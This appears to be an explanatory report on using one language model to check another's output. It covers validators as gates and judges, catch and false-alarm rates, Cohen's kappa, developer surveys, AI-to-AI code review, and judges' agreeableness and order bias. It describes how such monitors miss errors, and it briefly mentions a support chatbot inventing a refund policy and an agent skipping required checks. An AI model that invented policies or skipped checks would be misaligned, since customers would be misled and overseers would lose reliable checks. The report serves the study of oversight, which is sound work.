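# Using one language model to validate another's output, and how the validator itself can be checked

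## What does it mean for one language model to validate another?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Developers train it on very large collections of text, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Kumar and Mishra (2025), lists known failings of these models, including false statements presented as fact and different answers to the same question when a user rewords it.

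Companies that use language models in customer-facing products often add a second model call that only checks the output of the first. The model that writes the answer is the generator, and the model that checks it is the validator. Papers and product guides also call the validator a judge, an evaluator, a guardrail or a monitor. It may be a different model from the generator, or the same model with different instructions.

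### One refund, one check

For example, the delivery company DoorDash had a support chatbot that would misread a status field in a customer's order history and then suggest a refund policy that did not exist, according to ByteByteGo's *How DoorDash Built a Testing System to Evaluate LLMs*.

Suppose an online retailer allows returns within 30 days and deducts a 10 percent restocking fee from opened items. A customer wants to return opened headphones bought 20 days ago for €120. The generator drafts a friendly reply promising a full refund of €120, but the policy allows only €108. Before the reply goes out, the retailer's software assembles a second prompt and sends it to the validator.

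That prompt contains instructions that set the task and the form of the answer, a standard that defines what counts as acceptable (here, the refund policy), the draft itself and, usually, source material such as the conversation and the order record. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk for testing validators and published the prompts word for word. Their standard is a list of eight rules. For instance, the support model must look up the order before judging it, confirm eligibility before moving any money, and escalate the case when the customer does not qualify. The prompts then list named failure types, such as refunding an unauthorised amount or promising something that nothing in the record supports.

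A validator cannot check anything its prompt leaves out. At Mohammadi's refund desk, a support model that skips the eligibility check but refunds the right amount sends the customer the same reply as one that followed the procedure. A validator given only the request and the reply therefore cannot tell the two cases apart. When Mohammadi gave the same validating model the full record of steps and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults that had left the reply unchanged and none of 100 faultless runs.

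A validator needs the rules as well as the facts, because a true statement can still break the rules. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a referral scheme in which one customer invites another and each earns a bonus. The support model can look up the inviter's bonus, but the disclosure rules forbid sharing that figure with the invited friend, even though it is accurate. The validator in that system therefore receives the rulebook along with the dialogue and the case records, and checks compliance separately from factual support.

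The validator's answer can be a single word. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) studies validators that return only BLOCK or ALLOW. Mohammadi's validator instead fills in a form with its reasoning, whether the case is faulty, the first step that went wrong, the type of failure, and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. The reasoning comes first so that the model generates it before the verdict, although Mohammadi cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answer. For the headphones, the validator would enter "faulty" on this form and note that the draft ignores the restocking fee.

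Other validators compare several candidate answers. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, write the general case as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the validating model, the Cs are the candidates and R is the result. The validator usually returns a score or a pass/fail label for a single candidate, and it can also rank two or more candidates or select the best. A retailer might use a validator to choose between two drafts of the same reply, but the preferred draft may still be unfit to send, since both may promise too much.

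Ordinary software then acts on the verdict, releasing the reply if it passes. If the reply is rejected, the simplest course is to withhold it and send a stock message. NVIDIA describes a support assistant that either falls back on "I'm sorry, I am unable to help with this request" or hands the customer to a human agent. The software can also ask the generator for another attempt. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used this method to produce simulated contact-centre dialogues. Several validators voted on whether each turn followed its assigned guideline, and the generator used their feedback to rewrite failed turns until they passed.

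Actions are worth checking as well as replies. If the support model can issue refunds itself, money may move before anyone reads the reply. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, advises placing the check next to the tool that causes the side effect. For sensitive actions, it describes a pause in which the software records the proposed action without executing it, waits for approval or rejection, and then resumes the same run.

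### Judges and gates

The validator in the headphones example is a gate, because its verdict determines whether the reply is sent. A judge scores or compares outputs for evaluation, usually afterward. For example, the retailer might run a judge overnight on a sample of the day's conversations to see whether last week's change to the generator helped. The same model with the same prompt can do either job.

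Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation*, describe both at DoorDash, in the system that answers couriers' questions. A response must pass the gate before the courier sees it, and the gate has two layers. A program that needs little compute first measures how closely the draft matches passages in the company's help articles. If the draft fails that check, a language model examines it for factual grounding, coherence and compliance.

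A judge's mistakes distort a score, but they may partly cancel over thousands of conversations if they don't lean too far in one direction. A gate's mistakes affect individual customers, and some do more harm than others. Jawad and colleagues, writing about gates that screen incoming requests for attacks, point out that a missed attack can expose the whole system, whereas a wrongly blocked request mainly makes the product less useful. They conclude that a developer should first set the tolerable rate of missed attacks, then let through as much legitimate traffic as possible within that limit.

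A gate also adds delay, and it can fail. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) mentions running an internal validator alongside the response in some cases, so that the user does not wait and the company can still intervene. This makes the distinction between gate and judge less clear, since some of the output may already have reached the user. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its guardrail software described a default under which the run continued if the validator failed to execute, for example because of a mistyped model name. Developers had to switch on a strict mode to get an error instead, so a retailer that overlooked the setting could have gone weeks without noticing that its validator was not running.

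### Prompted models and trained classifiers

The retailer's validator is a general-purpose model with the refund policy in its prompt, so if the restocking fee rises to 15 percent, someone only has to edit a line of text. But Jawad and colleagues note that rewording such prompts even slightly can change the verdicts.

The older alternative is a small model trained only to classify. In the traditional method OpenAI describes, people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and the model learns to tell them apart. The classifier infers the rule from the examples and "never actually sees the safety policy", so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining. Such classifiers are fast and cheap to run, and OpenAI found that those trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, its model for reasoning directly from whatever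 policy a developer supplies.

Recent work mixes the two approaches. Yang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the values set in training) on 1,400 computer-generated examples of airline customer service. It beat leading general models at spotting breaches of written guidelines, and the skill carried over to other industries. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a trained guardrail with 4 billion parameters that takes its policy at run time, as a prompted model does, so a developer can now use a small validator and still edit its policy. On a test with changing policies, the guardrail scored 88.2, against 88.8 for a general model with 26 billion parameters.

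### Four measures

To find out how good its validator is, the retailer needs something to compare it with. Suppose qualified staff go through 1,000 of the generator's drafts and find 50 of them wrong. Their verdicts serve as reference labels. The validator then checks the same 1,000 drafts, with these invented results:

| | Validator rejects | Validator passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 40 | 10 | 50 |
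| Correct drafts | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong drafts that the validator rejects, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of correct drafts that it rejects, here 95 of 950, or 10 percent. Neither rate is very informative without the other. One small model that Mohammadi tested flagged 297 of 300 faulty cases, a catch rate of 99 percent, but it also flagged all 100 faultless cases.

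The base rate is the share of all drafts that are wrong before any checking, here 50 of 1,000, or 5 percent. It depends on the generator and its workload, but it affects what share of the validator's rejections are justified. Of the 135 rejected drafts, only 40 are wrong, about 30 percent. If half of all drafts were wrong, the same validator would reject 400 wrong drafts and 50 correct ones, so 89 percent of its rejections would be justified. Mohammadi's reply-only validator had a catch rate of 61 percent and a false alarm rate of 33 percent. At a base rate of 5 percent, only 9 percent of its flags would be correct.

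Many papers instead report agreement, the share of cases on which the validator and the human labellers give the same verdict. The retailer's validator agrees with the staff on 895 of 1,000 drafts, or 89.5 percent. A validator that passed every draft would agree with them more often, on 950 drafts, but would catch no errors.

Chance-corrected agreement removes this illusion. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that two raters would reach by luck, given how often each of them rejects:

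κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The staff reject 5 percent of drafts and the validator rejects 13.5 percent. If the two sets of rejections were independent, both would reject a draft 0.7 percent of the time and both would pass it 82.2 percent of the time, so *p*ₑ is about 0.829. Kappa is then (0.895 − 0.829) / (1 − 0.829), or about 0.39. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of the validator that passes everything.

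Papers differ in what they call a "positive". Jawad and colleagues count a malicious request as a positive, so a missed attack is a false negative. Mohammadi likewise calls a flag on a faultless case a false positive. But *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) uses "false positive" for an incorrect judgment that a checker accepts as correct. The €120 promise that the validator misses is therefore a false negative under the first convention but a false positive under the second. The terms "catch rate" and "false alarm rate" avoid this confusion.

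### Where the name came from

The term "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM means "large language model") became standard after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* for a practice that they and others had already begun to try. They wanted to rank chat assistants on open-ended requests, such as writing a travel blog post, which have no answer key. Six models answered the 80 two-turn questions in their benchmark, MT-Bench, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on which of two answers was better. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, judged the same pairs.

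Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85 percent of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81 percent of the time. Random picking would have produced 50 percent agreement. With ties included, the figures were 66 and 63 percent, against 33 percent for random picking. These results, now more than three years old, show which answer people preferred, not whether a reply obeys a refund policy. Among later benchmarks, *JudgeBench* (2024) tests validators on answers that are objectively right or wrong, and *CompliBench* tests them on written business rules.

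### Who checks the checker?

A pass from the validator is only as reliable as the validator. The retailer's staff had labelled all 1,000 drafts, which is the only reason it knows that 10 wrong ones passed. Without those labels, it would see 135 rejections and 865 passes but couldn't calculate the catch rate. A program that rejected 135 drafts at random would produce the same totals while catching about seven of the 50 wrong ones.

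One response is to have another model, which Silva and colleagues call a meta-judge, review the validator's verdicts. They observe that developers widely use language models to assess other systems but seldom examine the assessments, beyond comparing them with human labels. But the meta-judge is also a language model, so someone has to measure its catch rate too. It may also miss the same errors as the validator. If both models overlook that the customer opened the box, both will approve the €120 promise and it will go out.

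In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) asks, "who or what monitors the judges?" He argues that when nobody knows the right answers and nobody wants to take the judges on trust, each monitor needs its own monitor, and this continues indefinitely unless something other than another model's opinion, such as human labels or a fixed test, can stop it.

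## Why do developers use a language model as the validator?

The online retailer could have paid an employee to read every draft, or written a short program to compare the promised refund with the policy. Developers may give the job to a language model instead for one of two reasons. The efficacy explanation is that models catch enough bad outputs and raise few enough false alarms. The scarcity explanation is that developers need some check on every output and can't afford any other.

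Developers may use a language model as the validator because it works well, because people and exact tests are scarce, or for both reasons, but the two reasons predict different behaviour. If developers choose it because it works well, they would probably measure its catch rate before relying on it, and some would prefer it even where people or exact tests are available. If they choose it because the alternatives are scarce, model validators would be most common in work that has no tests, and teams would keep using them while complaining that they are unreliable. Human review of the validator's verdicts is weaker evidence of which reason applies, since a careful team might keep it even with a good validator.

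The evidence so far on why developers use a model as the validator comes from surveys, interviews and public records of code review. A cleaner test would offer developers a human reviewer, an exact checker and a model at the same price and record which they chose.

### What teams with deployed systems do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is a study of agents, which are language models that use tools and work through a task in several steps. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of which concerned systems in production or pilot use. One team's agent prepared insurance approvals for clinicians, and another helped software engineers sort through incidents.

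All the survey questions were optional, and 31 respondents with deployed systems answered the one about evaluation methods, which allowed several answers. Of these respondents, 74 percent used human checking, 52 percent used a model as judge, and 42 percent used rules. With so few respondents, the 52 percent figure has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. That margin does not account for any bias from recruiting many respondents through the researchers' own networks. The figures also do not separate judges from gates.

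Developers usually combined a model judge with human checking. In the survey, 12 of the 16 respondents who used a model judge did so, or 39 percent of all respondents. Every interviewed team that used one did too. The judge scored its confidence in each response, and experts reviewed the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. This saves expert time, but it depends on the judge giving bad responses low scores, because experts never see most of the high-scoring ones.

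The interviews also suggest that teams settled on this mixture because they lacked benchmarks and quick real-world feedback. Three quarters of them had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs. Building such a benchmark could take months of collecting and labelling data, especially in regulated fields where little is public. One company's clients each had their own tools and style of dialogue, so no single benchmark would fit them all. When an AI insurance agent makes a mistake, its developers may learn of it only through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval.

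Pan and colleagues suggest that rules are less common because customer support, human resources and compliance require judgment, which a check on an output's form cannot provide. Coding was the exception because a compiler and a test suite quickly show whether a program works. This pattern would be expected if developers use language models because other automatic checks are scarce, although the evidence comes from the accounts of a few teams.

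LangChain, which sells software for building and evaluating agents, found similar shares in its own survey of 1,340 people, which closed in early December 2025. According to LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, 59.8 percent of organisations that evaluate their agents use human review and 53.3 percent use model judges. They use models to cover more outputs and people to review outputs in depth. Of the respondents with agents already in production, 22.8 percent did not evaluate them at all, so a model validator would not replace any existing evaluation for these teams. The survey may overstate how common model judges are, because it was public and LangChain's customers had good reason to answer it.

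Model validators seem less popular as gates on an agent's actions. For *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), the investment firm Amplify Partners surveyed more than 1,000 engineers with two software companies, Notion and Vercel. The engineers' top two safeguards for agents were human approval and withholding permissions, and there was no consensus on anything else. Notion (2026) adds that 65 percent of teams using agents let them change data with a person in the loop, while 25 percent give them full autonomy. The share of teams using agents that let them change data rose from 52 to 89 percent in one year, so people have many more actions to approve and are more tempted to approve them without reading them.

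### What developers say about the choice

Nahar, Kästner and colleagues came closer to asking developers why they use model validators in *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024). They interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and then surveyed its developers, 182 of whom answered the questions about language models. Nine of the twelve product teams they spoke to used model validators somewhere. In the survey, 50.6 percent of respondents had tried them, and only 3.3 percent had tried them and did not find them useful.

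The main benefit was less manual work, and 76.6 percent of respondents reported laborious testing by hand. The teams wanted to measure qualities such as fluency and consistency, for which many different outputs could be acceptable. They usually had no oracle, which is what software testers call anything that establishes the right result. One interviewee recalled repeated arguments over what counted as a bug.

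Yet 65.6 percent of respondents also agreed that evaluations using language models were unreliable and often took several attempts to interpret. Interviewees called the validators "flaky" because their verdicts differed on similar responses. Teams therefore used them for a first pass and had people verify the results. These answers fit the scarcity explanation better than the other, since an unreliable tool can still be useful if the alternative is reading everything by hand.

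Neither explanation accounts for why some teams used a model to check whether generated code was syntactically correct, which a parser can determine exactly and with very little computation. Nahar and colleagues consider this over-reliance. The reason may be convenience, since a team that already runs a model validator can add another criterion by typing a sentence.

The Microsoft interviews also showed that privacy rules barred engineers from reading what commercial customers typed or what the model answered. The engineers had to debug the product without seeing its output, a problem that more money would not solve. A validator running inside the service could examine this text without showing it to an employee, if the same rules allowed it.

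However, a lack of good tests does not always lead developers to use a model. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. One called standard benchmarks "bordering on useless", but only three actively used a model judge. One of the three used it to check whether a chatbot's answers were based on the documents it had retrieved. A fourth practitioner considered a model judge but rejected it as a "black box" whose verdicts nobody could trace. Far more relied on user feedback (17), experts (15) or informal trials they called "vibe checks" (12).

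Differences in who took part probably explain some of the contrast with the other surveys, where about half of respondents used model judges. These 19 participants included designers and marketing staff as well as engineers, while Pan and colleagues recruited partly at events for people who build agents.

Researchers tend to give both explanations. *From Code to Courtroom* (2025) cites a survey in which 84 percent of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because it takes time, money and specialised knowledge. *Bridging HCI and AI Research for the Evaluation of Conversational SE Assistants* (2025) attributes the growing use of model judges to their low cost and frequent agreement with people. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes scarcity most bluntly, saying that deployed services use model judges as a substitute when they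 have no test oracle.

### The alternatives, one by one

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, gives rough figures for four ways of checking outputs, based on ranges that earlier studies reported:

| Method | Cost per 1,000 outputs | Time | Correlation with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | $1,000 or more | Days | 1.0 (the baseline) |
| Model judge | $10–50 | Hours | 0.70–0.85 |
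| BERTScore | $0.10 | Minutes | 0.40–0.60 |
| Exact match | $0.01 | Seconds | Not applicable |

BERTScore estimates how close a text is in meaning to a reference answer. At these prices, a model judge costs at most a twentieth as much as human review. Human review scores 1.0 only because every method is compared with human labels, so the table cannot show a model doing better than a person. The figures are approximate, and the correlations vary widely by task.

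**Human reviewers** can check anything they understand, including cases nobody foresaw when writing the rules. An employee who knows the refund policy would catch the €120 promise. But at a dollar or more per draft, reviewing every reply could cost the retailer more than it saves by generating them, and a customer in a live chat will not wait for a reviewer to work through a queue. Reviewers also interpret the same criteria differently and lose concentration.

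**Rules and schemas** are the simplest check for the retailer's particular error. A schema specifies an output's form, such as a field named "refund" that holds a number. If the generator has to fill in that field, a single line of code can multiply the price by 0.9 and reject €120 every time, so no model validator could do better on that error. But the rule checks only the field, so it would pass a draft that enters €108 there and promises "all your money back" in the text.

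Microsoft's teams extended this approach to accept a range of answers, using search patterns, lists of approved answers and measures of similarity. In the survey, 43.3 percent of respondents had tried a method of this kind. Filters can also reject too much. One interviewee's team learned that its guardrails were doing this when a frustrated user wrote about it online.

Developers can also combine rules with a model. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems in which people and agents work together, computes whatever it can from the recorded state of the task, including whether the agent respected limits on protected actions. It uses a model judge only for outcomes in natural language and for the quality of the interaction. A retailer could similarly use a program to do the arithmetic and a model only to check whether the wording of a reply matches the approved amount.

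Tests run the output and compare the result with the expected one. They suit code and take little effort to run once written, but they find only the faults their author thought to look for. Developers can't run a support reply, but they can test its generator on a fixed set of perhaps 50 to 200 cases after every change to the prompt.

In Commey's own experiment, such a set included 30 questions that a small model had to answer from supplied documents, with citations. Adding some generic rules to the prompt cut the number of passes from 26 to 9. A developer who ran the set before release would have caught the problem. But a good result only describes the generator's performance on old cases, and it can't stop a later bad reply about the headphones.

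Some newer validators run their own checks, such as looking up evidence, before they return a verdict. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of these systems, compared five of them on three benchmarks and found uneven gains on the benchmarks that measure people's preferences. A verdict from such a validator is partly a test result and partly a model's opinion, because a model still has to decide which checks to run and what the results mean.

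**Comparison with a reference answer** requires someone to write the right answer in advance. Exact matching works for an order number but fails on prose, where two correct replies may share few words. Similarity measures allow for rewording, but they may rate two replies as almost identical when the only difference is that one promises €120 and the other €108. References are even harder to prepare for conversations, because developers can't anticipate everything a customer might say. A live reply normally has no reference at all.

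**Repeated sampling** asks the generator the same question several times and looks for disagreement. Five answers cost about five times as much as one, but nobody has to write a reference answer. Commey describes a related technique, metamorphic testing, which rewords the question and checks that the answer stays consistent. If three drafts give €120, €108 and €120, at least one is wrong. But if the generator overlooks the restocking fee every time, all three will give €120 and the check will miss the error. Running a validator several times has the same limit. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites a large evaluation in which judges agreed with their own earlier verdicts more than 95 percent of the time and were still systematically biased.

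None of the simpler automated methods can check free text that is written live and has no prepared answer to compare it with. People can check such text, but only slowly. If a product sends thousands of replies a day, its developers can often realistically choose only between having a model check every reply and having people check a small sample.

### When AI products review AI-written code

AI review of AI-written code grew quickly in 2025, even though code can often be checked with tests. This suggests that a shortage of tests is not the only reason developers use models as validators. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, measured these reviews on GitHub, where many software projects keep their code. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it is added to the project. The researchers searched public records from January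 2024 to April 2026 for traces that coding products leave, such as a credit line in the text or an account name that the vendor controls.

The researchers identified 2,830,284 AI-written pull requests, of which 248,641, or 8.8 percent, received at least one AI review. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Each count includes the 4,773 pull requests that received both kinds of review. Same-product cases rose from 40 in the first quarter of 2025 to 57,080 by the third, and cross-product cases rose from 57 to 25,492.

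GitHub's assistant, Copilot, reviewed 166,442 of its own pull requests, which is 80 percent of the same-product total. Without Copilot's pull requests, the split is close to even, at about 41,700 same-product and 37,800 cross-product. Pull requests from Cursor and Claude Code, two other coding products, almost always got their AI reviews from a different product.

Convenience probably accounts for much of this. TechInformed's *Anthropic adds Code Review to Claude Code for enterprises* points out that GitHub made Copilot's reviewer generally available in April 2025, inside a workflow that many teams already used. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb note that same-product review may simply be part of an integrated workflow. A team that leaves a built-in reviewer on may never have compared it with other options, so the team's choice is weak evidence for either explanation.

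Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on each of its own pull requests and 1.49 on those by other products, the opposite of what one might expect if products went easy on their own code. Devin and Amazon Q showed similar gaps, while OpenAI's Codex commented about equally on both. But a minority of pull requests with many comments produced most of the difference, and typical pull requests in the two groups received similar numbers of comments. The two groups may also differ in the size of the changes or the programming language. A reviewer can also leave many comments and still miss a serious bug.

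Review timing isn't a good guide to leniency either. The median wait for a first AI review was 4.7 minutes for same-product pairs and 1.2 minutes for cross-product pairs, but Copilot, one of the slower reviewers, dominates the same-product group. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also looked at CodeRabbit, which reviews code but doesn't write it. It suggested restructuring in 35.0 percent of its comments on Claude Code's code and 10.5 percent of its comments on Copilot's. Differences in the code itself may explain the gap.

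The study cannot show how often these reviews were right. It identifies products, not the models inside them, so a cross-product review may still come from the same underlying model. People may also have reviewed many of the same pull requests. The 8.8 percent applies only to code that the researchers could attribute to an AI product, and they may have missed some reviews.

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, gave two reasons for using a model to review code when it released a model-based reviewer, as Ticong (2026) reported on 9 March 2026 in *Anthropic Introduces ‘Code Review’ to Catch Coding Mistakes Early*. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that human review had become a bottleneck after code output per engineer grew 200 percent in a year, and that the new reviewer often catches bugs that people miss. A person still gives final approval. Before Anthropic began using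 the reviewer internally, 16 percent of pull requests received substantive comments, and afterwards 54 percent did. These are the vendor's figures for its own product, and they don't show how many of the comments were correct.

Even in coding, where tests are plentiful, too few people have time to read the code. Tests show whether a program behaves as the tests' author expected, but a reviewer may also notice a confusing design or a case that nobody tested. As models write more code, reviewing it takes longer.

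### Reasons for adoption and evidence of accuracy

The surveys and interviews suggest that developers use a language model as the validator mainly because they lack alternatives, especially affordable human review. Developers mention missing benchmarks, slow feedback and laborious manual checking far more often than any measurement of how many errors the model catches, and many keep people involved because they do not trust the model's verdicts. Most of this evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved since. Some teams may now choose a model validator because they have tested it and found that it works.

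A developer's reasons for choosing a validator do not show how well it performs. A team may adopt one in desperation and find that it is accurate, or choose one for its reputation and never notice the errors it misses. Microsoft's developers were satisfied, but they would not have known about errors that both the validator and the staff missed.

Some teams measure how often their model judge agrees with people. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do administrative work in healthcare, uses a model judge for 521 subtasks, or 30.7 percent of the total. To check the judge, the benchmark's developers picked 30 subtask attempts it had passed and 30 it had failed. Two people reviewed each attempt without seeing the judge's verdict. The judge matched 112 of the 120 human reviews, or 93.3 percent, which is the same rate at which the reviewers agreed with each other. With only 60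 attempts, the true rate of agreement between the judge and people could plausibly be anywhere from 87 to 97 percent.

Results elsewhere depend on the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but agreement varied widely with the task, scoring instructions and model. In software engineering, *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) concluded that model judges could replace people on some tasks but should not be used alone to judge code summaries. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, describe an experiment in which an older model, Llama 2, judged the quality of software requirements. The model agreed moderately with experts on simple requirements and poorly on complex ones, which take people the longest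 to check.

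## How often does a validating model catch a wrong output?

In tests, validating models have caught anywhere from under 25 percent to 100 percent of wrong outputs. The lowest rates come from 2024 and 2025 models that checked written feedback for students. The highest come mostly from newer models that checked short pieces of code, and many of these models also rejected a lot of correct code.

### Feedback on 366 faulty programs

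In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to correct each of 366 faulty Python programs, written by high-school students for 69 assignments, and to write comments that would help the student fix it. Each model then acted as a validator, marking the comments from all 14 as valid or invalid. The validator saw the assignment, the student's program, the generating model's corrected version, the comments and the test results, and had to write a short analysis before each verdict.

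People supplied reference labels for six of the generators, and labeling five of them took about 200 hours. A comment counted as invalid if it gave wrong advice or referred to code that was not in the program, and 7.5 percent of the comments were invalid.

Most validators rejected less than 4 percent of the good comments, but they typically caught less than 25 percent of the bad ones. Jain and colleagues call this pattern "agreeableness bias". Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest catch rate, 53.5 percent, but it also rejected 16.2 percent of the good comments, more than any other model.

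Rejecting a comment is hard because the validator has to work out what the student was trying to do, what the program actually does, and whether the advice would fix the mismatch. A comment can also identify the bug correctly but recommend a fix that doesn't work.

### Less accurate than no validator

Suppose a validator with a catch rate of 25 percent and a false alarm rate of 4 percent checks 1,000 outputs, 75 of which are bad. It catches about 19 of the 75 bad outputs and wrongly rejects 37 of the 925 good ones. It therefore judges about 19 bad outputs and 888 good ones correctly, for an accuracy of 90.7 percent, which is lower than the 92.5 percent it would get by accepting everything.

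| | Bad outputs caught (of 75) | Good outputs rejected (of 925) | Correct verdicts | Bad share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Typical validator | 19 | 37 | 90.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 150 | 81.5% | 4.3% |

Sorting the rows by the last column instead of the one before it reverses their order. Gemini 2.5 Pro gives the fewest correct verdicts but leaves the fewest bad outputs among those it accepts. The typical validator lowers the share of bad outputs only from 7.5 to 6.0 percent, and it rejects about two good outputs for every bad one it catches. It is therefore worth using as a gate only if letting a bad output through does more than about twice as much harm as blocking a good one. Its agreement with the reference labels, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa), is about 0.24.

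### Votes, a veto and a correction

Jain and colleagues wanted to help developers decide whether to switch to a new generator, so they needed to know what share of its comments were good. Most validators overestimated this share, but the largest error was an underestimate of 17.6 percentage points. One validator's verdicts implied that 75.2 percent of Qwen Coder Plus's comments were good, while people judged 92.8 percent to be good.

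A majority vote of the 14 validators reduced the largest error only to 14.8 points. Much of that error came from the 9.7 percent of verdicts that the researchers could not use, for example because a validator had misquoted the comment or invented a label such as "partially valid". After they repaired most of these verdicts, the largest error fell to 4.8 points. Even so, the majority vote caught only 19.2 percent of the bad comments, because the validators that objected to a bad comment were usually outnumbered.

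The researchers then let any four of the 14 validators veto a comment. The veto caught 30.9 percent of the bad comments, accepted 95.5 percent of the good ones, and reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. The error is small largely because the validators' mistakes cancel out. At the rates in the 1,000-output example, the veto would miss 52 bad outputs and reject 42 good ones, so it would estimate the share of good outputs at 93.5 percent when the true share is 92.5 percent. That estimate is useful if the validator serves as a judge, but a gate with the same rates would let the 52 bad outputs through.

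A lower threshold would catch more, but about 26 percent of the bad comments got past all 14 validators, so no way of counting votes could have caught those. The researchers also needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

Their last method estimates each validator's error rates and corrects for them. If a share *g* of a generator's outputs is good, and a validator accepts a share *a* of good outputs and catches a share *c* of bad ones, then the share it accepts overall should be:

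*P* = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *c*)

For the typical validator in the example, this is 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.75, or 94.4 percent. With 14 generators and 14 validators, the researchers had 196 observed values of *P* to estimate 42 unknowns, one *g* for each generator and an *a* and a *c* for each validator.

The observed values alone were not enough, because a high acceptance rate can come from either a lenient validator or a good generator. Without any human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one generator made the method about as accurate as the best vote, and labels for five reduced the largest error to 1.2 points, averaged over the six ways of leaving one generator out. The method assumes that a validator's error rates are the same for every generator. It also improves only the overall estimate, so a developer still would not know which comments were bad.

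### Raw agreement, rankings and order bias

The way a validator's developers report results can also make it look better than it is. For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April of that year from 21 judge models from nine companies. The judges compared pairs of answers from three benchmarks. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, JudgeBench has answers that are objectively right or wrong, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

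On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people on 79 to 85 percent of the comparisons, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. The drop from raw agreement to kappa ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 points across the judges. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well these judges can tell answers apart.

Luck can't explain the whole drop. If two raters would agree by luck a third of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9 percent agreement should give a kappa of about 0.77, but the reported kappa is 0.51. The raw figures leave out comparisons that people called ties, while the kappas probably include them. With ties included, the agreement rates that Zheng and colleagues reported for MT-Bench correspond to a kappa of about 0.49 between GPT-4 and people, and about 0.45 between one person and another. A kappa near 0.5 on this benchmark may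 therefore reflect differences in taste as much as the quality of the judge.

JudgeBench separates the judges far more clearly than MT-Bench does. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.88 on JudgeBench and Mixtral 8x22B only 0.27, while on MT-Bench the two were within 0.10 of each other. Some judges moved by as many as 14 places in the rankings from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and near the bottom on JudgeBench. GPT-4o scored 0.31 on JudgeBench and GPT-5.4 scored 0.61, but on MT-Bench they scored 0.451 and 0.457. A developer who wants a validator to catch factual errors would therefore learn little from how well it predicts which answer people like.

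The researchers also showed each pair in both orders to test for order bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its position. An unbiased judge should choose the first answer about half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 points of half, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points away and Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away. Both biased judges were almost perfectly consistent when they repeated a comparison (about 0.99 out of 1 for reliability), so rerunning them alone would not have revealed the bias.

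The order of the answers tended to matter more on harder questions. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 7.7 percent of MT-Bench pairs when the answers were swapped, and on 25.3 percent of JudgeBench pairs. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. A developer can guard against this by asking for a verdict in both orders and treating a changed verdict as a tie. The problem doesn't arise when a validator checks a single refund reply, because there is no second answer.

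Earlier judges were often criticized for length bias, a preference for longer answers regardless of quality. In this experiment the bias had almost disappeared. The correlation between difference in length and verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. But the researchers used only one set of instructions for comparing answers. They also switched off the built-in reasoning of seven of the newer models, so those models may behave differently in normal use.

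### What the validator can see

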